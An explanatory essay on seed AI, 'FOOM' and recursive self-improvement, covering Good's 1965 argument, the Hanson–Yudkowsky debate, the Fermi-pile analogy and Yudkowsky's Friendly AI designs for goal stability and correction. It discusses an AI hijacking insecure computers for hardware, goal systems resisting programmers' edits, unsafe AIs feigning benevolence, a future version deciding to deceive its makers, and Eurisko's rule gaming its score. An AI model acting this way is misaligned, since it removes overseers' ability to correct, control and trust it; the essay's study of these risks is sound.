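# Could a friendly or empathetic seed AI go FOOM? Recursive self-improvement, returns to intelligence and the stability of values

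## What a seed AI is and what "going FOOM" would mean

A seed AI is a program built to understand and rewrite its own design, so that each improved version carries out the next round of improvement. The idea comes from writing published between the late 1990s and about 2013, much of it on mailing lists, blogs and the website of a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the institute, expected such a program to climb from below human ability to far above it, possibly within hours. This climb was nicknamed "FOOM". Yudkowsky also argued that good goals could survive it if they were built in properly at the start. Critics doubted that the climb would be so fast or that the goals would survive, and some people held that an AI with good goals would not want that much power.

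### Good's argument of 1965

The reasoning behind FOOM is decades older than the word. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, put it into a few lines. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
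2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 is sound. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine designs better than people do, so it can build a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor (the next version of a system, whether a rewritten self or a newly built one) and to the successor after that.

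Step 4 needs more than this, because a chain of ever better machines can still make little progress overall. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the next is 5 per cent better than the first, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving but never get even 22 per cent above the starting point. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers later closed this gap by assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Most of the dispute about takeoff is about that assumption, or about weaker and stronger versions of it. John von Neumann had already allowed for both outcomes in work published in 1966, which described a critical size for machines that build machines. Below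 that size the process degenerates, and above it the process can become explosive.

Another gap in Good's argument is that a machine able to design a better machine may have no reason to do so, or a reason not to. Good famously wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop this condition. Good was not a pessimist, though. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine".

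### Starting the chain lower down

Good's chain begins with a machine that already surpasses every human. He looked mostly to the brain for how to build that first machine, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how assemblies of neurons store meaning. Yudkowsky moved the start of the chain below human ability and proposed that the machine would improve from there by modifying itself.

In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, with which it could build its own infrastructure. He added that this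 requires self-awareness only in the sense of having a model of oneself, which is a separate matter from whether the program has conscious experience. Two days later he wrote that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, which puts its first appearance no later than March 1999.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that a program below human level could still help to engineer itself. Human ancestors evolved complicated machinery for seeing, moving and remembering long before general intelligence appeared, so intelligence helped to build almost none of it. A designed AI could instead start as a complete but crude general mind and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. People would still have to do an enormous amount of work first. In a mailing-list message of the same year, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort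 of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving and 10 per cent into making it Friendly, a word he used in a special sense.

Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, was a partial precedent for a seed AI. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. One such change turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". The rules were pieces of program code, and many alterations crashed, so Eurisko discarded them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, but noted that it had no general intelligence and fell far short of rewriting itself at every level.

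### Learning, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Very little of the software that improves with use resembles a seed AI. A spam filter, for example, sorts mail more accurately as users mark messages as junk, because each marked message updates its estimates of which words indicate junk. But the procedure that updates those estimates stays exactly as the programmers wrote it.

One-off self-improvement goes a step further, because the program works on itself. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into faster machine instructions. Its makers can run it on its own source code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. The gains stop because the new compiler runs faster but contains the same optimising rules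 as the old one, and applying those rules again no longer improves this code.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements. For example, a program might discover a better method of searching for algorithms, adopt it, and use it to find a still better method that the old search would have missed. Yampolskiy distinguishes a system that buys more of the same kind of memory, which makes it faster but no better at improving itself, from one that engineers a new and faster type of memory, which might qualify. He also writes that true recursive self-improvement would escape diminishing returns, but the definition shouldn't require this, because a recursive process can still slow to a stop, and whether returns diminish is in dispute.

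On this account, human history is partly recursive. Writing, science and computers help people invent more things, but the brain that does the inventing has changed little since before agriculture. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level that progress hardly touches, and a seed AI would have no such level. He was using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by 2001, and it has been the standard name for the loop ever since.

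In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. He did describe an "indirect" form, in which people and AI systems develop better AI together, and self-improvement in late 2026 looks much more like that than like one program editing its own source code. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are racing to automate AI research. Their AI agents and human researchers build the next model together, so the loop involves a whole laboratory and each cycle produces a successor model.

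### Hard, soft and local takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which means ability far beyond that of humans in practically every field. Definitions of a "hard" takeoff vary, even within single documents. *Creating Friendly AI* gives "days or hours" in its glossary and "weeks or hours" in a table of assumptions. A looser definition, better suited to the present debate, covers anything fast on a human timescale, from hours to a couple of years. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, according to *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. It might be slow because the learning demands too much of the hardware, or because the AI has to wait for feedback from the physical world.

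"FOOM" is the casual name for a hard takeoff and imitates the sound of something going up in flames. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the subject in a long series of posts on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The earliest use of the term that a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum could find is the title of Hanson's post of 19 November 2008, "AI Go Foom", which summarised the position he was about to argue against. It is uncertain whether Yudkowsky had said it first, but he readily adopted it.

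The debate was as much about whether a takeoff would be local as about how fast it would be. In a local takeoff, one system or project outgrows the rest of the world. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson describes the claim he was resisting, that a cheap, unnoticed AI of initially low ability, "a small project machine in a basement", becomes able to take over the world in perhaps a weekend. A takeoff can be fast without being local. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth that the world economy would double about every month after the next jump, but a great many people and firms would still share the gains. Yudkowsky thought monthly doubling far too slow if the next big invention was a self-improving AI, and far too fast if it was, say, a series of drugs that each added five points of IQ.

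Early writers often used "the Singularity" where later writers would use one of these terms. Yudkowsky used it to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Others used it to mean runaway technological progress in general, or a point past which nobody can predict anything. AI alignment researchers have largely stopped using the word.

### Friendly and empathetic

"Friendly", with a capital F, is a technical term, and its everyday meaning is misleading here. Yudkowsky introduced it in 2001 for AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He said it did not imply any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. Under his working standard, which centred on people's own choices, a Friendly AI does not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to address them where it sees them, and tries to fulfil people's requests.

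The standard for Friendliness applies to any AI that can make real-world plans, however far it develops beyond that point, so good behaviour today is not enough. For this reason Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is stupid or misinformed. The AI's supergoals, which it pursues for their own sake, have to last, as opposed to its subgoals, which it pursues only as means. A mind stronger than every other could still be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Yudkowsky made this point when Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates all the others, objecting that the word refers to final values and final behaviour.

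An empathetic AI, by contrast, is supposed to be benevolent because it shares what others feel or accurately represents their point of view.

An AI can be Friendly without having empathy, or have empathy without being Friendly. Yudkowsky's Friendly traffic controller sends cars down whichever side of the road minimises accidents, and it doesn't need to feel anything about the people in them. A system that shares people's distress and badly wants the distress to stop, on the other hand, might alter their brains, without asking, so that they never feel distress again. *Creating Friendly AI* contains a similar case, an AI whose highest aim is to satisfy people and which takes the short cut of modifying them to be satisfied. Both of these systems would break the rule against involuntary alteration. Accurate perspective-taking is even less of a guarantee of Friendliness, since a good swindler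 has it too. Empathy could still turn out to be a reliable way of making an AI Friendly, but that needs an argument, because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

### Three questions in one

"Could a friendly or empathetic seed AI go FOOM?" therefore combines three questions. Could such an AI take off at all, given how much each improvement helps with the next? Would its values survive as it rewrote itself? Would it choose to take off if it could? The answers are largely independent. If the AI could take off but its values would not survive, the result would be the outcome Yudkowsky feared most, a superintelligence that began well but no longer wants what its makers wanted. If a benevolent AI would choose not to take off, it might stay at a modest level forever while a less scrupulous one went ahead.

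Yudkowsky's early answer was yes to all three questions, provided the designers did their work properly. He thought that a hard, local takeoff was most likely, and that a well-built Friendly AI would protect its goals as it changed and could take on enormous power without abusing it. Hanson expected growth to come from a whole economy of systems that trade and copy from one another, so no single machine's values would settle the future. Others accept the self-improvement loop but expect each round to be harder than the last, so that progress continues without exploding. Those who put their hopes in empathy trust it more than any list of goals. The philosopher David Pearce, who was sympathetic to that approach, thought the intelligence explosion might happen in humans themselves. The subtitle of his 2012 chapter, as cited in the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* entry, describes "recursively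 self-improving organic robots" modifying their own source code. Sceptics doubt that a mind can verify a successor smarter than itself, or that values learned in training will last through many rounds of modification. Some also argue that a truly benevolent AI would hold back, either because no good agent would take so much power or because it would want its makers' guidance to keep pace with its abilities.

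## The case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky had the core of his argument by September 1998, when Hanson questioned him about it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Hanson asked why a seed AI working alone should find a long run of large, easy improvements to its own design, when economies and AI research had mostly advanced through many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that its progress would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that if a gain in intelligence makes the program enough better at improving itself to produce another gain, the program improves rapidly until it runs out of improvements it can find. Otherwise it stops, and its makers have to add computing power or rework the design by hand. He expected slow progress only where people were helping in this way.

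He didn't claim to be certain. Nature contains no self-enhancing minds to compare with, so he relied on a mental model of how one would work and spent the next ten years developing it. The fullest version is a series of blog posts he wrote for the debate with Hanson in November and December 2008.

### What a machine could do to itself

By 2002 Yudkowsky had listed advantages that a mind in a computer might have over a human one. The most basic is access to its own code. People can examine their thoughts but not their neurons, and they cannot watch themselves store a memory, let alone change how they do it. A program could read and rewrite the instructions that store its memories.

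A seed AI might also have a sense for code, perceiving its structure as directly as people perceive shapes. People recognise a face at once because a large part of the brain is devoted to vision, but they have nothing similar for computer programs. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out the picture one pixel at a time. An AI with a sense for code could become a better programmer than its makers while it was still less intelligent than them in most other ways.

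A machine could also run through long chains of simple reasoning far faster than a person, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps in that time. It could add hardware too. The human prefrontal cortex is about six times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that growth took roughly five million years. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as it did in 2002, the same sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, and a project that attracts new funding can buy it immediately.

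Finally, a program can be copied, and each copy has all the skills of the original, whereas a new human expert needs decades of upbringing and training. Yudkowsky cared less about the number of copies than about how closely they could work together. They could exchange memories and skills directly instead of describing them in words, and might even merge. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he argues that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them would achieve less than one who has read them all and can connect their contents. Similarly, four chimpanzees cannot do one person's job, although a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's.

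Of all these advantages, the AI's access to its own code now looks the least convincing. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected at the time that a real AI's program code would be small and already well optimised, and that the mind would consist of a vast number of learned "coefficients and connections", which the AI might understand no better than people understand their brains. Today's large neural networks fit that description. Another reader replied that there is nothing magic about "self", because an AI that can build a better AI has no need to edit its own code. The objection therefore counts against the idea of a program rewriting itself, but not against a series of AIs that each build a better successor.

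### Why recursion is different

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), later a chapter of the debate book, Yudkowsky argued that human progress had not changed the brain's own circuits. Science helps an engineer design a better bridge, but the bridge doesn't improve the engineer's brain. He was replying to several readers who said that humanity had been improving itself for thousands of years and that he was describing nothing new.

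Evolution has the same limitation. One adaptation of the brain often made others possible, but evolution kept working by the same blind variation and selection. Yudkowsky called such processes "weakly self-improving" because each improvement can enable others, while the process that produces them stays the same. Brains do have some influence on their own evolution, since people who prefer clever partners affect the next generation's brains, but they have far less control than a designer would.

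By contrast, an AI that writes a better algorithm for its own memory starts its next job with a better memory, because it is both the improver and the thing being improved. Yudkowsky read history as showing steady or slightly accelerating progress while evolution worked on brains, and roughly exponential progress while unchanging brains worked on knowledge. He saw no reason for either pace to continue once the results improve the brain that does the work, just as a saver who starts reinvesting the interest should not expect the same income every year.

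In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes testing whether feedback is strong enough to matter by boosting the output and seeing whether the rate of progress jumps. Engineers at the chip maker Intel use computers to design computers. If they received machines from ten years in the future, he guessed, the next doubling of computing power might take 17 months instead of 18. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips, with robots and sensors fast enough to keep up, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He did not think this second scenario was realistic, but used it to show the difference between using a product and running on it. His guess about the real Intel is open to question. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on the machines of 1998. Yudkowsky thought Intel would manage with clusters of old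 computers, but admitted that he did not know.

### The uranium pile

His best-known illustration of feedback is the first nuclear reactor, which he describes in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In 1942 a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, and if k is above 1, it grows.

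Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th in place, his team began to pull out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons. Each time they moved it, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 pm Fermi had them pull it out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let the pile run.

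That small margin determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. If it starts with 1,000 neutrons and k = 1.0006, the next generation has 1,000.6, and after about 1,155 generations there are 2,000. In 28 minutes the number can double 14 times, a 16,384-fold increase, to more than 16 million. At k = 0.9994, about an eighth of one per cent lower, the same number of generations reduces the original 1,000 to less than one.

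For a self-improving AI, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky works through a generous case, an optimising compiler that normally runs out of time before it has found every possible speed-up. Running the compiler on its own code makes it 20 per cent faster, so it can find more speed-ups in the time allowed. Further runs raise the total gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8, but never above 25. Here k is 0.2. When k is below 1, an initial improvement of size 1 produces a total improvement of 1/(1 − k).

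The nuclear pile is good evidence that a process can behave quite differently on either side of a threshold even when its underlying conditions change smoothly. Years of modest results from AI therefore do not show that the next improvement will be modest too. Yudkowsky later remarked that an almost critical pile had indeed existed about an hour before the first critical one.

But Fermi's pile cannot show that AI has such a threshold within reach. Fermi had a tested theory for predicting the layer at which the pile would go critical, as a reader pointed out, and Yudkowsky had no equivalent. Yudkowsky also accepted that the comparison was inexact. Each neutron does the same thing as the last, while an AI has to keep finding new improvements, so its k could only be a rough average. Growth past the threshold could also be slow. With a k of 1.0006, the reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two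 minutes because a generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second on average. If each round of self-improvement took a week, the same k would double an AI's ability in 22 years. A hard takeoff needs very short rounds or a k well above 1.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Yudkowsky thought that cascades and insights, as well as recursion, could push k above 1. In a cascade, one advance makes different ones possible, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He thought Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-modifying rules, stalled because it lacked insight.

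Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for the space-war game Traveller and became champion without ever having played a human. Lenat also used it to design circuits. Most of the thought behind the program went into writing its rules in a form that let them alter one another without always breaking. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than evolution or the human mind. Yet its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and although Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules himself, he eventually could not push it any further.

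Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, without understanding why a rule worked, so it could rewrite itself but was bad at choosing what to write. He concluded that full access to one's own workings is of little use without the intelligence to use it. He therefore never expected a stupid program to become a genius unaided. He expected the real FOOM when the AI became able to do AI theory, at which point it should be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code, though a slower cascade might begin earlier.

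According to Hanson in the debate book, Lenat instead came to think that clever design was overrated and that AI programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He therefore started Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed the project, writing that if someone replaced every English word in Cyc with a random symbol, the program might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but it would have no knowledge of the world.

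This quarrel matters for takeoff because if ability comes mainly from good design, one brilliant idea could transform an AI overnight, but if it comes mainly from knowledge, the AI has to spend time acquiring it. Eurisko's failure fits both explanations, so it shows only that self-modification is not enough. Later AI has not settled the matter. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, which suggests that typing in facts by hand was the wrong method but supports Lenat's belief that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge.

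### Hardware waiting to be used

An AI just below the threshold might cross it by getting more hardware, without any new idea. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines one that runs on a thousand processors and is improving so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It then breaks into badly protected computers all over the internet, or finds profitable work and rents machines legally. If 10,000 times as much hardware makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also runs on all the new machines, so it helps more than it would have before and is more likely to lead to another. Adding uranium to a pile similarly raises k, because each neutron passes through more uranium before it can escape.

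This is an example of hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that AI cannot yet use well. Once it can, all of that power becomes useful at once. Yudkowsky contrasted the roughly fivefold growth of the brain over five million years with an AI that might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky suspected a second overhang in the speed of the chips. A 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. This doesn't mean that a computer could think 20 million times as fast, because the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. But Yudkowsky guessed that much of this parallel work only makes up for the slowness of neurons. If so, a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster could think faster than a person while using less total computing power than a brain.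 A reader called this plainly false and compared the brain to a graphics chip, whose power comes from parallel processing. Yudkowsky offered no experimental evidence for the idea, and the rest of his case doesn't depend on it.

### Why a moderate pace would be a coincidence

Yudkowsky also argued that a slow takeoff was unlikely. When improvement feeds on itself, he wrote, it should either fizzle out or explode, and only "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" would make it advance at a pace that people could comfortably follow. He called this the soft-takeoff keyhole. A reader objected that if he couldn't calculate the course of a takeoff, he had no grounds for ruling out one that took six months. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still know how small a gap it would have to pass through to hit the Earth.

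*What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) estimates that a processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century. A takeoff might need far fewer steps or far more, so it would be a coincidence if the number fell between those two figures. If a takeoff happened at all, it would therefore probably be very quick by human standards.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the number of steps is equally likely to fall at any power of ten and that only thinking takes time. The reader who had raised the six months made a better objection when he pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI, and that even later it would rely on them for parts. Its pace would start within the human range because people would set it, as they still partly do in the AI laboratories of 2026. Compound growth can also run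 at any rate, from 3 per cent a year to 3 per cent an hour, so feedback alone does not make a moderate pace unlikely.

### The objection that self-improvement need not cascade

Tim Tyler, a programmer who often commented on the debate, raised a simpler objection. A machine that learns to make loops in computer programs run faster can use the trick to speed up its own code, but this doesn't lead to further improvements. Tyler had worked on tools that tidy up code automatically, and he said they had advanced through thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sudden jumps. He expected machines to take over programming in the same gradual way.

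Yudkowsky replied that his compiler example made the same point. He agreed that most self-modifying AIs would get nowhere, and wrote in another discussion that such a process could stay stuck "for a billion years". His claim was about the rare system whose improvements open up enough new ones, and he thought somebody would build it because several groups were already trying. In his view, the change only had to be fast enough for the leading project to build up an advantage over everyone else. Another reader added that people had written all of Tyler's tiny steps, so their pace was weak evidence of what would happen once machines could write them faster.

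This deals with Tyler's example, since the failure of many systems does not show that all will fail. A third commenter asked the harder question of what would happen if k stayed between about 0.3 and 1 for decades. By the rule for a pile below the threshold, every improvement people make has twice its direct effect when k is 0.5 and ten times its direct effect when k is 0.9. People and AI together would then make rapid progress long before any AI could do so alone, and by the time the first AI crossed the threshold, many others would be nearly as capable. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think this stage would be short.

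### What the argument assumes about returns

In the texts of 1998 to 2008, Yudkowsky's assumptions about returns to intelligence are scattered over many pages. Collected, they are these:

1. People can build an AI good enough for its own improvements to keep the process going.
2. From then on, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar value, and this continues until the AI is far beyond human ability.
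3. Better designs do not become much harder to find around the human level. His evidence was that evolution shows no sign of having slowed down as it approached the human brain.
4. Good design contributes more to ability than accumulated knowledge does.
5. Extra hardware makes an AI noticeably more capable, if not in proportion. He drew partly on the growth of the human brain, though by 2013 Yudkowsky was warning that this growth is no direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.
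6. Thinking is the main bottleneck. The AI can learn what it needs from little data, and it seldom has to wait for experiments, factories or people.
7. One large mind gets more out of the same hardware than many small ones.
8. Returns have no natural tendency to fall at just the rate that would keep growth moderate.
9. The physical limits on intelligence are far above the human level. Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if they were not, since people are merely the first species clever enough to ask.

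The outcome depends on which of these assumptions is false. If improvements stop leading to enough further improvements, there is no explosion. If the AI has to wait for experiments and factories, there may still be an explosion, but only as fast as those allow. If many small minds do as well as a single large one, the takeoff could be fast without any one system getting far ahead of the rest.

### If it takes two years

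Yudkowsky thought his core argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years, or about 10^17 serial steps, rather than a week. Much of it does. The AI would still end up far more capable than people, and its goals would still matter enormously. Its makers would still be wise to get those goals right beforehand, because two years is a short time to solve a problem he considered extraordinarily difficult.

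The claim that one project could take the whole world by surprise is weaker. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after a year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Some of his readers pointed to Apple and hedge funds, which guard their secrets well, but another asked what the project would do if a team member threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals.

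Noticing the takeoff might not help much. If an AI's ability doubled every month for two years, it would have only 1/4,096 of its final ability after the first year, and might still look unimpressive. But a second project six months behind would have time to start its own takeoff, which it could hardly do if the first took only a week. A two-year takeoff is also more plausible, because it leaves time for some experiments, some new chips and a lot of human help.

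## The claim that a Friendly AI would keep its own values

The outcome of a takeoff depends on the AI's final goals, whether the takeoff lasts a week or two years. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected good values to survive any amount of self-modification without being locked in place. He thought the AI's own goals would give it reasons to stay Friendly each time it rewrote itself, and that it would also correct its makers' mistakes in defining Friendliness.

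An AI could keep exactly the goals it has today, or it could stay faithful to what its makers were trying to express as its understanding of that improves. The 2001 design aims for faithfulness. The better-known argument that an AI will guard its goals, from about 2008, is about keeping them exactly as they are. If the programmers get something wrong at the start, an AI that keeps its exact goals would preserve the mistake, while one that stays faithful to what they meant would correct it as it came to understand them better.

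### Self-improvement as a means

In the 2001 design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal. Everything else is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. Self-improvement is desirable because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. The AI therefore has no reason to make an upgrade that would leave it cleverer but no longer Friendly.

Programmers might want a young AI to improve itself instead of helping whoever is nearby. Yudkowsky warned them against making self-improvement a separate supergoal with a higher value than Friendliness, though this is the easy way to do it. He thought they should ask themselves why they want the AI to improve. The reason is that a stronger Friendly AI will help more people later, and an AI given that reason will divide its efforts correctly without a second supergoal.

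Many people had asked him whether a subgoal such as curiosity might grow until it displaced Friendliness. He replied that a subgoal cannot promote itself, because a single decision process chooses every action, including changes to the AI's own code, and judges each one only by how much Friendliness it is expected to produce.

This is true of a system built that way, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that habits could cause trouble even there. Suppose a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6.22 and 6.53 for eight weeks, then one day asks at 7.13. An AI that has got used to starting with "six" might answer "six-thirteen". An intelligent AI would want to prevent such slips, and most would be harmless. But if a habit of this kind affected the AI's decisions about changing its own goals, he thought it could cause a catastrophic failure of Friendliness.

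### Why imposed rules would not last

Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-altering rules, had already shown how a system can corrupt its own standards. One of its rules quickly reached almost the highest possible score, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had to prevent the rules from modifying a small part of the program.

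Yudkowsky thought a protected core would work for a young AI but not for one that understood and could rewrite all of its code. In such a system, a feature lasts only if the AI's own goals justify it. In his words, "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable." A fast sorting algorithm is easily justified. If someone swaps it for a slow one, the AI will swap it back, and if someone also deletes every record of the fast one, the AI will eventually invent it again. A craving for ice cream has no such justification, so writing it into the source code would work in the long run only if the programmers could produce the same effect by typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream".

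Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1940s science fiction, require robots to avoid harming people, obey human orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. The laws are restrictions added from outside, so they have the same weakness as the craving. If nothing in the AI's goals supports them, the AI will sooner or later treat them as an error and remove them. The programmers could forbid the AI to change the laws, then forbid any line of thought that might lead it to question them, but they would soon have reason to fear every increase in the AI's intelligence.

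The argument works against rules that are separate from the AI's goals. If the Three Laws were its supergoals, it would have reason to keep them, including their loopholes. The 2001 design avoids this problem because the AI treats even its source code as information about what its programmers thought best, and it can weigh that information and sometimes reject it.

### Unity of will

Safeguards are still possible in this design, but the AI has to agree to them. Yudkowsky thought it would, because he expected it to have no special attachment to itself. When John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", she hears it as advice to look out for Sally Smith, a substitution that people make automatically but an AI need not. If humans and the AI all think about the AI in the third person, they can reach the same view of how far to trust it. Yudkowsky called this "unity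 of will".

A young Friendly AI would probably recommend precautions for another AI that was new and untested, so it should recommend the same precautions for itself. It should also accept a rule against hiding its thoughts from the programmers, because a future version that concludes it ought to deceive them is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason for deception. The present AI can foresee this and help build a tamper-proof log that would record the intention to deceive before the later version could act on it.

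Disagreements would remain, but Yudkowsky expected disputes about facts to shrink as both sides learned more. The AI could also put off settling many disagreements, since it could correct a small human mistake later, when it was wiser.

Unity of will is hard to distinguish from an imitation of it. An AI with bad goals also has reason to accept precautions and agree with its programmers for as long as they can switch it off. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful enough to stop pretending. A log of the AI's thoughts would help only if it began before the AI learned to disguise them, and if people could read it without the AI's help.

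### Correcting the goal itself

So far the design assumes that the programmers have given the AI the right supergoal. Yudkowsky expected them to make mistakes, and he saw that an ordinary goal system would resist correction. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete one. Its future self will work towards all three only if the AI stops them, so by its present standards it should stop them.

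His solution has three parts. The following example, adapted from one of his, shows what each part corrects. Programmers have told a traffic-control AI, one vehicle at a time, that 4,144 vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. For the next vehicle, a programmer means to type 40 but types 4.

**External reference semantics** makes the supergoal a hypothesis about something outside the AI, in this case the right way to run traffic. The programmers' statements are evidence about it. After 4,144 identical instructions to use 40, the AI has some reason to expect another 40, so it can query an instruction that says 4. When the programmer types "I meant 40", the AI accepts the correction as better information about the right speed, because its goal was to find that speed rather than to set 4 miles per hour for its own sake.

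The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In an example of Yudkowsky's, the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to 90 per cent of unFriendly actions but to only one in 10,000 Friendly ones. Out of 100,000 such cases, 10,000 actions would be unFriendly, and the programmers would object to 9,000 of them. They would also object to 9 of the 90,000 Friendly actions. If the programmers do object, the chance that the action is unFriendly is therefore 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the objection.

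**Shaper/anchor semantics** deals with mistakes in the programmers' reasoning. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral judgements, such as a belief in equality or a dislike of arbitrary exceptions. Suppose the programmer really did mean 40, because she wants as few accidents as possible and believes 40 is the safest speed. If accident records show 30 is safer, the AI can keep her aim, correct her factual mistake and suggest 30. An anchor is a judgement she holds without knowing all her reasons. She might feel that traffic should avoid a certain street at night and be unable to say why. The AI would look for the reason, and would not drop the request if her first explanation turned out to be wrong.

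**Causal validity semantics** extends the same treatment to the AI's design. The AI sees its code and its whole goal system as the result of people trying to build something, and it repairs whatever differs from what they intended. For example, the programmers might have built the traffic AI so that accident records could never affect its idea of good traffic. That design would be wrong even if all the AI's goals were sensible. Once the programmers explained this, the AI should agree and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to give up even causal validity semantics if the programmers came to regret it.

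To understand any of this, the AI needs to distinguish what people type from what they mean. He proposed starting with simple typing errors. For example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that her finger slipped. The AI could then move on to errors of fact and eventually to errors of moral reasoning.

An AI's willingness to accept correction is not enough if the correction comes too late. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary conversations, a programmer tells the AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. He objects, and the AI cheerfully agrees to revise its goals, but by then it has transformed the American Midwest. In the next version, the AI remembers that it has misunderstood its goals before. It reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if its plan is right, so it asks the programmer before acting.

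The design also needs a standard for deciding which of a programmer's values to keep, since an AI that copied one person faithfully would copy that person's prejudices. Yudkowsky proposed relying on what almost all humans have in common. He expected selfish wishes to cancel out across humanity, because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic wishes would add up. He offered no evidence that the altruistic wishes would form one coherent morality, and he called his conclusions here very tentative.

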